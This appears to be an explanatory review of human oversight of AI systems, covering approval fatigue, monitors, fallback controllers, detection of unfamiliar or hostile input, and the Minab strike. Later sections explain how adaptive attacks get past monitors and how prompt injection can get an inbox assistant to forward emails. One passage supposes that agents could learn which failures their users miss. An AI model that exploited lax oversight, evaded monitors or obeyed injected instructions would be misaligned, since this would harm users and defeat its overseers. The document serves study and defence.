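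Fit is much harder to measure than over-reliance, and Pfaff gives commanders no threshold for judging when it has become too poor. The proposal still relies on human judgement, but it moves that judgement from one person with a minute to decide to a group that can compare many decisions.

### Supervising AI agents

The problem is most acute with AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files, running programs and sending messages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires.

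A typical coding agent asks its user for permission before certain actions. To answer well, the user has to know what the agent is trying to do, what it has already done and what the next action could affect. But the agent produces plans, reasoning and results faster than anyone can read them. Users end up approving one request after another and stop looking closely, which developers call approval fatigue. According to Mitchell and colleagues, even experienced programmers assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) explains that passing tests is not enough because agents can produce the right output for the wrong reasons, so users need to review how an agent worked as well as what it produced.

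An emergency stop helps only if someone uses it in time. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that people may be unable to follow agents that work at superhuman speed, especially when several agents interact, and that some actions are irreversible. For example, an operator can't take back an email that a customer has already read.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train models on human approval. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries without reading the details, training may reward those summaries, which would make the next version harder to supervise. An agent might also learn which failures its users tend to miss. This is a prediction, and the paper reports no measurements of it.

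One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine's user evaluates pages, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions partway through a plan. The second task is harder, as they say, but their evidence that people are coping badly includes many self-reports and doesn't show how people will cope after years of practice.

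Their remedy keeps a human reviewer but requires less of their attention. An employer might let an agent edit files in one folder freely but require approval before it deletes data or spends money. Software can check properties that need no judgement, and the agent can group related changes for the user to review together. The employer can also schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and assign the review to someone who gains nothing from approving the work. These last three measures still work when the reviewer's judgement is failing.

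### Making people think before they accept

Several procedures are meant to improve the decision itself by changing when and how people see the AI's advice. The simplest is to have operators record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice, which counters anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who had seen the model's formula corrected its mistakes better when they had first estimated each price themselves.

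Judging first also creates a record from which a hospital could calculate Schemmer's two measures of how well its nurses use an early-warning tool's advice. But operators have to do the whole task themselves every time, so the AI no longer saves them work. They may also cling to their first answer, as Schoeffer and colleagues warned.

Requiring people to judge first is a cognitive forcing function, an intervention at the moment of decision that makes them think before they accept an AI's recommendation. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three of these with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). One made participants decide before they saw the recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third showed it only if they asked. The forcing functions reduced over-reliance significantly compared with simply showing people the recommendation and an explanation.

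Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Developers who compete for users therefore have little reason to include them, although an employer could require them. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, so the designs may be least helpful to those most inclined to accept advice without examining it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding such friction only when much is at stake. Before a consequential action, for instance, the software could display the question "What evidence would change your mind?" Limiting friction to these cases would reduce the burden on users, but the software would first have to detect that an action is consequential.

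Planted test cases measure an operator's attention but do not force it. The employer mixes known errors into the AI system's outputs and records how many the operator catches. The employer knows at once whether the operator has missed a planted error, whereas real errors are often discovered late or never. Mitchell and colleagues propose that operators who miss planted errors should be given a break, a change of task or retraining.

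A measured catch rate is imprecise unless there are many planted cases. An operator who catches 12 out of 20 has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 81%. With 120 out of 200, the interval narrows to between 53% and 67%. A few planted cases a month can therefore be enough to detect that someone has stopped checking, but not to tell which of two reasonably careful operators is better.

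Planting errors may also keep people alert. If 10 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the employer adds 40 planted errors, about one output in 21 is wrong instead of one in 100. If Zerilli and colleagues are right about attention, the operator should check more. But the employer can plant only kinds of error that someone has thought of. A false score for a real patient could also delay treatment, so the software would have to reveal the test as soon as the nurse responded.

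Employers can monitor operators in less intrusive ways, for example by checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers may reuse the data to judge staff performance. Staff who know this may learn to satisfy the measure, perhaps by leaving each case open longer without reading it.

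### Limits, abstention and redundancy

Engineers can remove the need for some operator decisions by having software enforce the limits on a system's use. AgileMD warns that eCART is not for children, but currently a nurse has to remember this. The software could check the patient's age and withhold the score. Similarly, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires an autonomous weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to break off or ask the operator before continuing.

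Software can enforce a limit only if it has the data to check it. A patient's age is in the medical record and a weapon can track its own position, but a rule about transplanted hearts fails if nobody has noted the transplant in the record.

For cases within the envelope, a system can abstain, meaning it gives no answer when it is unsure. Suppose the earlier system, which is right on 950 of 1,000 outputs, withholds the 100 it is least confident about. If those 100 include 30 of its 50 errors, the other 900 contain 20, and the error rate among the answers it gives falls from 5% to 2.2%.

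The operator must then decide the other 100 cases without advice. Getting 85 right cuts the total number of errors from 50 to 35, but getting only 65 right raises it to 55. Abstention helps only if the operator gets more than 70 right, and cases that are hard for the software may well be hard for people too.

Redundancy means having a second component that can do the job if the first one fails. If two detectors each miss 5% of hazards and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard only 0.25% of the time. If half of each detector's misses come from a cause they share, both will miss it about 2.6% of the time, or ten times as often. For two models that read X-rays, the shared cause could be a hospital marker in their common training data.

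A backup can also be unusable when it is needed. The Patriot battery that fired on the Tornado lacked the codes for the second IFF mode, and a fault in the aircraft's power supply might have disabled both modes anyway.

### From an alarm to a safe stop

A fallback takes over when a monitor flags the system as unreliable, but switching to it can create new dangers. A drone that lands whenever its camera fails may come down on a busy road. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* describes a controller that always keeps a safe fallback available. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which means it plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again.

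The main test simulated an aircraft taxiing down a runway. A neural network used camera images to estimate how far the aircraft was from the centre line and which way it was pointing. The researchers had trained the network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings. In 20 runs with an ordinary controller, rain began after 20 seconds, the network's estimates immediately became less accurate, and every aircraft ran off the runway.

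The safer controller relies on the camera only while the estimates are good enough. The researchers defined this as an error of at most 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. They also assumed that the aircraft could always measure its own speed correctly, because this measurement doesn't involve the network. The controller then works as follows:

1. At each moment, the network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a separate program scores how unfamiliar the image is.
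2. The controller makes two plans. One continues down the runway, and the other brakes to a stop using only the speed measurement.
3. It accepts the pair only if the braking plan would keep the aircraft within 6 metres of the centre line, whatever the actual errors are within the permitted range.
4. Both plans begin with the same action. The controller can therefore carry out that action and still be able to brake safely afterwards.
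5. If the monitor raises no alarm at the next moment, the controller uses the new image to make two new plans.
6. If the monitor does raise an alarm, the controller ignores the new image and follows the braking plan it made a moment earlier, when the estimate was still reliable.
7. The aircraft stops and stays where it is.

The aircraft can stop safely without anyone recognising that the rain has made the camera unreliable, because the controller prepared the stop before the alarm.

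The researchers calibrated the alarm on 100 runs in varied weather, using a form of conformal prediction. The probability that the aircraft stays safe throughout a run is at least

1 − δ − 1 ÷ (N + 1) − d

Here δ is a risk level that the developers choose, and N is the number of calibration runs in which the network's error exceeded the permitted range. The last term, d, measures how much the conditions at the moment of failure differ between calibration and use. With δ = 8%, N = 49 and no difference in conditions, the probability is at least 1 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 90%. To guarantee 95%, the developers would need at least 20 runs in which the network failed, because with 19 the third term alone would be 5%.

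The researchers then ran 900 further tests. With a total risk tolerance of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would otherwise have failed. The rest stopped unnecessarily, and the controller cannot resume taxiing after a stop.

A second simulation shows how the fallback can slow normal operation. A drone had to cross a road where it must not land. The controller slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only after finding a path from which it could still reach safe ground. A simpler controller kept the drone flying and searched for a landing place only after the drone's vision had failed, and the drone came down on the road.

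The guarantee weakens if conditions change. An aircraft calibrated in rain and snow may encounter smoke, and nobody can calculate d for conditions the developers have never recorded. The method also requires a good model of how the vehicle moves and a state in which the vehicle is safe without its camera. A stopped aircraft is safe if nothing else is using the runway, but a hospital patient may still be in danger after the software stops. An early-warning tool that withheld its score could fall back on the simpler NEWS2, but this would protect patients only as well as NEWS2 does.

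### What rules require, and of whom

Laws and official policies divide the duty to notice failures in different ways. The European Union's AI Act gives some duties to the provider that develops a system and others to the organisation that uses it, called the deployer. Directive 3000.09 covers the US military's autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness standards sets requirements for autopilots on large aircraft.

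| Rule | What the developer has to do | What the rule leaves to the organisation or operator |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26 | State the expected accuracy and what is known to affect it. Enable people to detect anomalies, override outputs and stop the system. | The organisation assigns competent people with the authority to intervene, monitors the system and suspends it if it seems dangerous. |
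| Directive 3000.09 | Test the weapon realistically. Show its status and make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. | Commanders and operators use the weapon with appropriate care and within the law of war. |
| US exemption for decision-support software | Enable a health professional to review the basis for each recommendation. | The professional reviews that basis and does not rely primarily on the recommendation. |
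| US autopilot standard | Show which mode is active. Warn each pilot by sight and sound when the autopilot disengages. | The pilots take control. |

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A hospital could train its nurses, give them the authority to override a tool and monitor its use, and the nurses could still accept most of its wrong outputs. Mitchell and colleagues criticise such frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do without considering whether they realistically can.

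These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties will apply to standalone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI embedded in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review lists credit assessment in the first group and medical devices in the second, so the bank officer would gain these protections eight months before the nurse.

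Directive 3000.09 gives most of the responsibility to the armed services that develop and test the weapons. They must watch for changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that call for new tests, and substantial changes to its algorithms or targets can require a new review by senior officials. The directive's requirement to make clear which actions the system will take addresses the confusion behind the second Patriot shootdown. However, the directive exempts some supervised defensive weapons from senior review, including those that protect occupied bases from sudden or massed attacks.

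The directive's 2023 wording says that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that on 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, so this wording may no longer be in force. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that a Pentagon memo in January "apparently" removed the requirement.

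Developers and the military also disagree about who may set a system's limits. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a new Pentagon policy requires AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. Under the policy, a vendor could say that its model was too unreliable for a lawful use, but could not forbid that use by contract.

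The medical exemption relies most heavily on the operator. It is based on the assumption that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge it, and the experiments with heatmaps give reason to doubt this. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, and the FDA cleared eCART and Etiometry as devices. Even so, under the warning on Etiometry's clearance, the clinician is still responsible for reviewing the primary data.

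The autopilot standard makes the manufacturer responsible for making sure the pilots are alerted when the autopilot disengages. The pilots still have to work out why it disengaged and fly the aircraft themselves. In 2009, ice crystals briefly blocked the pitot tubes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disengaged. One pilot raised the nose, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people aboard died.

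### The work that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the main objection to designing the operator out of a system. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong, which is often harder than the routine work. With little practice at the routine work, the operator loses the skill and the feel for the process that a takeover requires. People are also poor at watching for rare events.

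The abstention example shows how this could undermine a safeguard. A hospital might introduce abstention when its staff get 85 of the 100 withheld cases right. If years of relying on the software lower that figure to 65, the hospital will make more errors than if the software had answered every case. The software's accuracy would look unchanged.

Engineers can avoid depending on the operator's judgement where the fallback needs no person, as with the taxiing aircraft. The paper on that controller criticises earlier designs for assuming that a fallback such as handing over to a human is always safe. An aircraft in flight, unlike one that is taxiing, can't stop, and many medical decisions have no safe default. In these settings, a design that relies on a human takeover still depends on the operator's judgement, and may require it when the operator is least prepared.

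Where a person has to remain the fallback, Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI. Doing this on real cases can add errors. If staff make errors in 10% of cases alone and 4% with the software, doing 100 of every 1,000 cases alone adds about six errors. The employer has to weigh these against the errors that practice prevents later. Practising on old cases with known answers avoids the added errors and gives staff immediate feedback, but they need paid time to do it. Judging each case before seeing the software's answer gives staff practice during ordinary work, which is a reason to do it even if it slows them down.

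Some expect better AI to make the question obsolete, since a system that reliably does what people want would need little supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such reliability, and that training on the approval of inattentive users could make systems worse. Bainbridge's argument suggests that as improvements make failures rarer, operators need more deliberate practice to stay ready for those that remain. But an employer who sees fewer failures each year may find it hard to justify paying for that practice.

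## Can software recognise unfamiliar, corrupted or hostile input?

The braking plan in the runway tests was useful only because a monitor detected that rain had spoiled the camera images. Systems that report their own limits depend on the same kind of detection. Its success rate varies considerably between unfamiliar inputs, false records and deliberately altered inputs.

### Why an unfamiliar input can look familiar

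Most detectors of unfamiliar inputs reuse the network that does the main task. Li and colleagues object to this. As an illustration, they trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. Fur is enough to tell a cat from a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and it placed the dogs among the cats in its feature space. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance to the training examples had an AUROC of 0.537 on the dogs, barely better than guessing.

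A test with only three classes is easy to criticise, so the researchers also examined four networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network they built an "oracle", a simple linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector has no unfamiliar examples to learn from. Even with this advantage, the oracles could not cleanly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, though a more flexible classifier might have done somewhat better.

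A detector's accuracy also depends on which features it uses. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a particular set of unfamiliar images from familiar ones, the AUROC of the distance score rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so developers would need to know in advance what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. The researchers also considered the usual remedies, including ensembles, bigger models, more data and an extra "unseen" class, and concluded that none of them removes the problem.

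In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that in some settings no method can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs, however much ordinary data it has. One such setting is when unfamiliar inputs overlap with ordinary ones. If a new infection produces the same pulse, temperature and oxygen level as an ordinary chest infection, an early-warning tool relying on those values cannot flag the new patients without also flagging the ordinary ones. Fang and colleagues also identified conditions under which detection can be learned, so their result is more discouraging for a general-purpose detector than for one with a narrow job.

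### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An operator mainly wants to know whether an output is wrong, and the familiarity of the input is only a clue. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows how far familiarity and correctness can diverge, using a network that classifies small photographs. The network was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% of moderately brightened ones and 37.9% of very bright ones. Nobody can say at which brightness the images stop belonging to the original distribution.

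A perfect detector would accept every original image and reject every moderately brightened one. Given 1,000 of each, it would reject 196 wrong outputs along with 804 right ones. It would also accept 63 wrong outputs, because the network makes mistakes on familiar images too. Even though it sorted the images perfectly, about four in five of its alarms would be for correct outputs, and it would miss about a quarter of the errors.

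Unfamiliar inputs and errors overlap more when the inputs belong to classes the network was not trained on. A network trained only on cats and dogs will misclassify any frog, so every frog the detector flags would have been an error. The detector still misses the network's mistakes about cats and dogs.

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. They concluded that excellent scores for detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and that the monitor with the best score is not always the one that catches the most errors. They recommend judging a monitor by the wrong outputs it rejects. They also found that developers can easily improve a monitor by removing from its training data the examples that the main network gets wrong. Otherwise, the monitor learns to treat those mistakes as normal.

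Conditions outside the laboratory can lower a system's accuracy without lowering its reported confidence. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that in 2021 was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence. It also cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, for Maven, the US military's targeting software. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather.

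### Robots that check their own progress

Monitors can be tested more strictly on robots because a failed task is easy to recognise afterwards. In 2026, two groups tried to detect failures in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Their results support different conclusions, partly because the groups set their alarms differently.

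In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) tested OpenVLA, a model that controls robots, on five simulated tasks. It completed 57 of 100 attempts with normal images and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle over part of the view. Mahato and Ren recorded the activity inside the network at each step and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to recognise the last steps before a failure. Within failed attempts, the best probe separated those steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another method, which measured how much the robot's chosen action varied when the image shifted slightly, scored 0.496.

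The probe did much worse when the researchers moved the camera image instead of blocking it, with an AUROC of 0.689. It also raised 3.32 warnings per attempt even with normal images, and the other probes raised between 3.97 and 6.05. Some of these warnings may have been justified, because 43 of the 100 attempts without disturbance failed. Repeated warnings were also likely because the researchers set the threshold at a level that 5% of steps would exceed, and an attempt consists of many steps.

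Both the good and the bad figures are best treated as provisional. The researchers trained and tested the probes on attempts with the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, and they counted warnings on the same runs they had used to set the threshold. It is also hard to explain why none of the 100 attempts failed with altered colours, when 43 had failed with normal ones.

The most encouraging result comes from Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CheckVLA*. Their robot, also simulated, does household tasks that require it to move around a kitchen and handle objects. Such robots usually commit to a short series of actions and carry them out without replanning, so if a cup slips from the gripper, the arm goes on moving as though it still held the cup. CheckVLA works as follows:

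1. A separate model predicts what the cameras should observe over the next few moments if the robot carries out its planned actions.
2. Software compares each new observation with the prediction.
3. Another program looks for discrepancies that persist or grow, and turns them into a risk score. A single odd frame counts for little, because contact and sensor noise often cause one.
4. If the score crosses a threshold, the robot replans the rest of the series.

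Liu and colleagues set the threshold using the highest standardised score from each successful attempt, so that about 95% of those attempts would finish without an alarm at any step. At that rate of false alarms, CheckVLA caught 77.9% of failures in time, compared with 48.6% for a version that used the camera images but not the planned actions. The planned actions help because a moving cup is normal if the robot is pushing it but a bad sign if the robot is supposed to be holding it still.

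Better detection helped the robot complete more tasks. It completed 36.1%, compared with 27.6% for a version that replanned about as often but at regular intervals. Replanning when the monitor raised an alarm accounted for 3.9 points of the 8.5-point gain, and the rest came from improvements in how the robot replanned and what it remembered.

The objection by Li and colleagues applies only partly to this approach. A network that only has to tell cats from trucks can ignore most of an image, but one that has to predict the next image needs to learn how objects normally behave. CheckVLA's risk program also learned from examples of failures and physical disturbances, which detectors of unfamiliar inputs usually lack. The limit on false alarms holds only for conditions like those in the calibration runs, and it does not guarantee that any particular share of failures will be caught. About one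 failure in five still went undetected until it was too late, and nobody has yet shown the same performance on a physical robot.

### Records that are false but look normal

Corrupted data poses a different problem because it can look just like accurate data. Suppose two database entries each describe a walled compound, with the same coordinate format, building type and military label, but one is wrong because it describes the site as it was ten years ago. Nothing in the entries shows which one is wrong, just as nothing about a recorded heart rate of 90 shows that it should have been 80. Mislabelled examples in the training data are worse, because they help define what the detector treats as normal.

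Software can catch such an error only by using information outside the entry's contents, such as the date of the last review, a second source or a fresh look at the site. A second database doesn't help if it contains a copy of the same old entry.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission attributed the attack to two US cruise missiles and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. By September the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, though Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US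 attack.

The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it had been fenced off from the base some time between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still had it coded as a military target when the file reached Central Command.

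An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a tool with no link to the official target database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. People later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably have passed this record, because one more Revolutionary Guard facility in a list of them is not unusual. A much simpler check did work. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", according to two of CNN's sources, and approved strikes that included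 the one on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) notes that the warnings were part of the platform in which staff developed targets.

Accounts differ on what Maven contributed. The system, built by Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blame the error on the analysts who built the target list over many years. On this account, the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base was a fixed target that people had chosen long before. AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search or an Iranian business listing would have revealed the school.

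Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* called AI's role in the strike unclear. According to EconoTimes's summary of a later Bloomberg investigation, people involved in the internal review said that Maven took in the outdated label and recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars, and specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site.

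In both accounts the false label came from people and their databases. The dispute is about whether Maven then used the label in a recommendation and whether that recommendation made staff less careful. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that asking only whether an AI mistook a school for a base is too narrow, because AI can also amplify errors it did not create. Cooper, quoted by Harding in *AI at war in Iran* (2026), says a human always makes the final decision on what to strike. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account and does not settle how much the person checked. The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late October 2026.

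After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also summarises Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added publicly available information and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

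These changes are sensible because they compare a record with other evidence instead of checking whether it looks normal. In Minab, there was a lot of conflicting evidence for such a comparison to find. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases, so a false entry it has flagged may remain there for the next user. The new flags also would not have helped in February if commanders had bypassed them as they did the old ones.

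### Images that depend on who takes them

Data can also go wrong when someone collects it. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an ultrasound system that used AI to assess thyroid lumps. The model's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe. The operators' own biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI's assessment and 69.2% afterwards.

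Each operator scanned five patients, so 40% means two right answers and 100% means five. If every scan had a 70% chance of a right answer whoever performed it, results ranging from 40% to 100% among 20 operators would be unsurprising. The experiment therefore does not establish that some operators are consistently worse at supplying images. It does show that the choice of view, the pressure on the probe and the focus can change the answer for the same patient. A test on a fixed set of stored images would not reveal this effect.

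A second example in the review, by Assaad and colleagues, shows the effect of changing only the imaging equipment. A model that assessed thyroid cells on 100 slides had an AUROC of 0.978 with images from a laboratory scanner and 0.895 with smartphone photographs of the same slides. When the researchers varied the colours of the training images, the AUROC for smartphone photographs rose to 0.960. Where developers can foresee a variation, training the model to tolerate it may be more useful than warning the operator about it, because the operator still gets an answer.

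Li and Wang want software to handle variations that training cannot eliminate by checking the quality of each scan and rejecting inputs it does not support. An ultrasound operator can respond to a failed check by repeating the scan, which takes a minute while the patient is still on the table, but someone who receives the images a week later can only discard those that fail.

### Attackers who know about the detector

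Dirt on a lens does not adapt to a monitor, but an attacker can. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever its score s is above a threshold τ. The attacker looks for an altered input x′ that meets three conditions:

- the model's output for x′ is the wrong one the attacker wants;
- s(x′) ≤ τ, so there is no alarm;
- x′ is close enough to a genuine input that a person would not notice.

With a monitor in place, an attacker must find an input that both changes the system's output and gets past the monitor. That makes the attack harder, but often not by much, because many monitors calculate their score from the same network that produces the output, and a method that can find ways to change one can usually find ways to change both. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten published detectors of adversarial inputs and got past them all with attacks adapted to each.

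Tests are easy for a monitor to pass when the attacker does not adapt to it. Guérin and colleagues included three standard attacks in their comparison of monitors, but used their default settings, which aim to fool the network and ignore the monitor. This is a fair way to compare monitors against careless attackers, but it cannot show what would happen if the attacker knew which monitor the system used.

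Attackers can also try repeatedly. If a monitor misses 5% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 45 attempts has a 90% chance of getting at least one through. A hospital could limit the number of attempts by locking an account after a few alarms. Locking accounts would not help if the attacker had a copy of the model and monitor and could practise in private.

Some defences change the model instead of watching its inputs. Developers can train it on inputs altered by attacks, which makes similar attacks harder, or use methods that prove no input change below a certain size can alter the output. These proofs don't cover larger changes, such as an intruder replacing a patient's potassium reading with a different plausible value. The hospital's best protection against that is to control who can edit the record.

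For language models, the main form of hostile input is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document that the model will read. An assistant summarising an inbox might find a message telling it to forward the other emails to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the stranger's message as one stretch of text, with no reliable marker of which parts it should follow. The hidden instructions can also be ordinary sentences, so a detector can't find them by looking for unusual pixels or values.

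Developers have tried filters that look for suspicious text, training that teaches models to ignore it, and prompts that mark outside material as untrusted. In October 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's rules). Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A low attack success rate in a developer's own tests is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the attackers in those tests could adapt.

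More promising designs assume that some injections will get through, and try to limit the damage. In one proposed by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues in 2025, a model that sees only the user's request writes the plan, and a second model, with no power to act, extracts information from outside text. A planted instruction then cannot add a step to the plan, but it can still supply false information, such as a wrong bank account number in an invoice, so the problem of records that look normal remains.

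### Whether language models know when they are wrong

A language model could make up for some of these weaknesses if it could identify which of its answers were likely to be wrong. There is good evidence that models can do this to some extent. Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that large models could judge fairly well whether their own answers were right, and could learn to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. Those predictions carried over only partly to new kinds of task, where they were less well calibrated.

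Newer models do better on some tests, though the scores need careful reading. The best Brier score on ConfidenceBench was 0.103. A model that was right on 88% of questions and reported 88% confidence every time would score almost as well, at 0.88 × 0.12, or about 0.106, even though its confidence would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A good Brier score can come from high accuracy as well as from recognising which answers are likely to be wrong, but only the second helps an operator pick out the wrong answers.

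Part of the difficulty may come from how developers grade models. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model should guess even when it has only a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Developers could score tests this way and state the penalty in each question. Their models would then decline more questions, which some users would find less helpful.

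Even a model that knew the limits of its knowledge perfectly could give a confident and accurate summary of an outdated record that calls a school a military base. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) recounts a CNN story about a US analyst who used AI to prepare an intelligence report on a Chinese ship. The report said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, which was entirely false, and military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. How the analyst used the AI is not public, so the error may have come from the model, the data or the analyst. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from.

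### Tests that would settle the question

For unfamiliar inputs, the disagreement is about how monitors perform in conditions their developers did not foresee. Mahato and Ren describe most of what a fair test would need, including separate tasks, starting positions and random seeds for training and testing. Developers should also fix the alarm threshold beforehand, and a separate team should choose the disturbances. The test should measure the share of wrong outputs or failed tasks that the monitor catches in time, and the number of unnecessary alarms per task or shift. If a monitor like CheckVLA still caught three-quarters of failures on physical robots in such a test, with an unnecessary alarm in one of every 20 successful tasks, the theoretical objections would matter little to its operator. If it caught far fewer than in familiar conditions, Li and colleagues would be right about the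 cases that matter most.

To test whether software catches false records, someone has to establish the truth independently. An army could draw target entries at random, have analysts examine new images of each site and count how many of the outdated entries its software had flagged. If 2% of entries were outdated, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 20, so the analysts would need to examine extra old entries to measure the software's detection rate with any precision. A hospital could likewise compare a sample of recorded vital signs with repeat bedside readings.

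To test a detector against attacks, testers would need full knowledge of it, time to adapt to it and a reward for succeeding. The useful measure is how much effort a successful attack takes, since a detector that adds a month of expert work to an attack may be enough to protect a loan application but not a weapon. Developers would have to repeat the test whenever attackers found better methods, even if the system had not changed.

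## Can people tell when an output is wrong?

When a monitor misses an error, the operator receives a wrong output that looks like any other. To test whether people recognise such errors, researchers show them both right and wrong outputs, usually with enough other information to tell which are wrong.

### Nurses with misleading predictions

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases. In the role of remote monitors, they saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results but could not see the patient. In one version of the task they worked without AI. In the others, the AI showed them a predicted probability that the patient would soon need emergency care, notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition, or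 both.

Participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies high and everyone else low. Compared with working without AI, they did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading.

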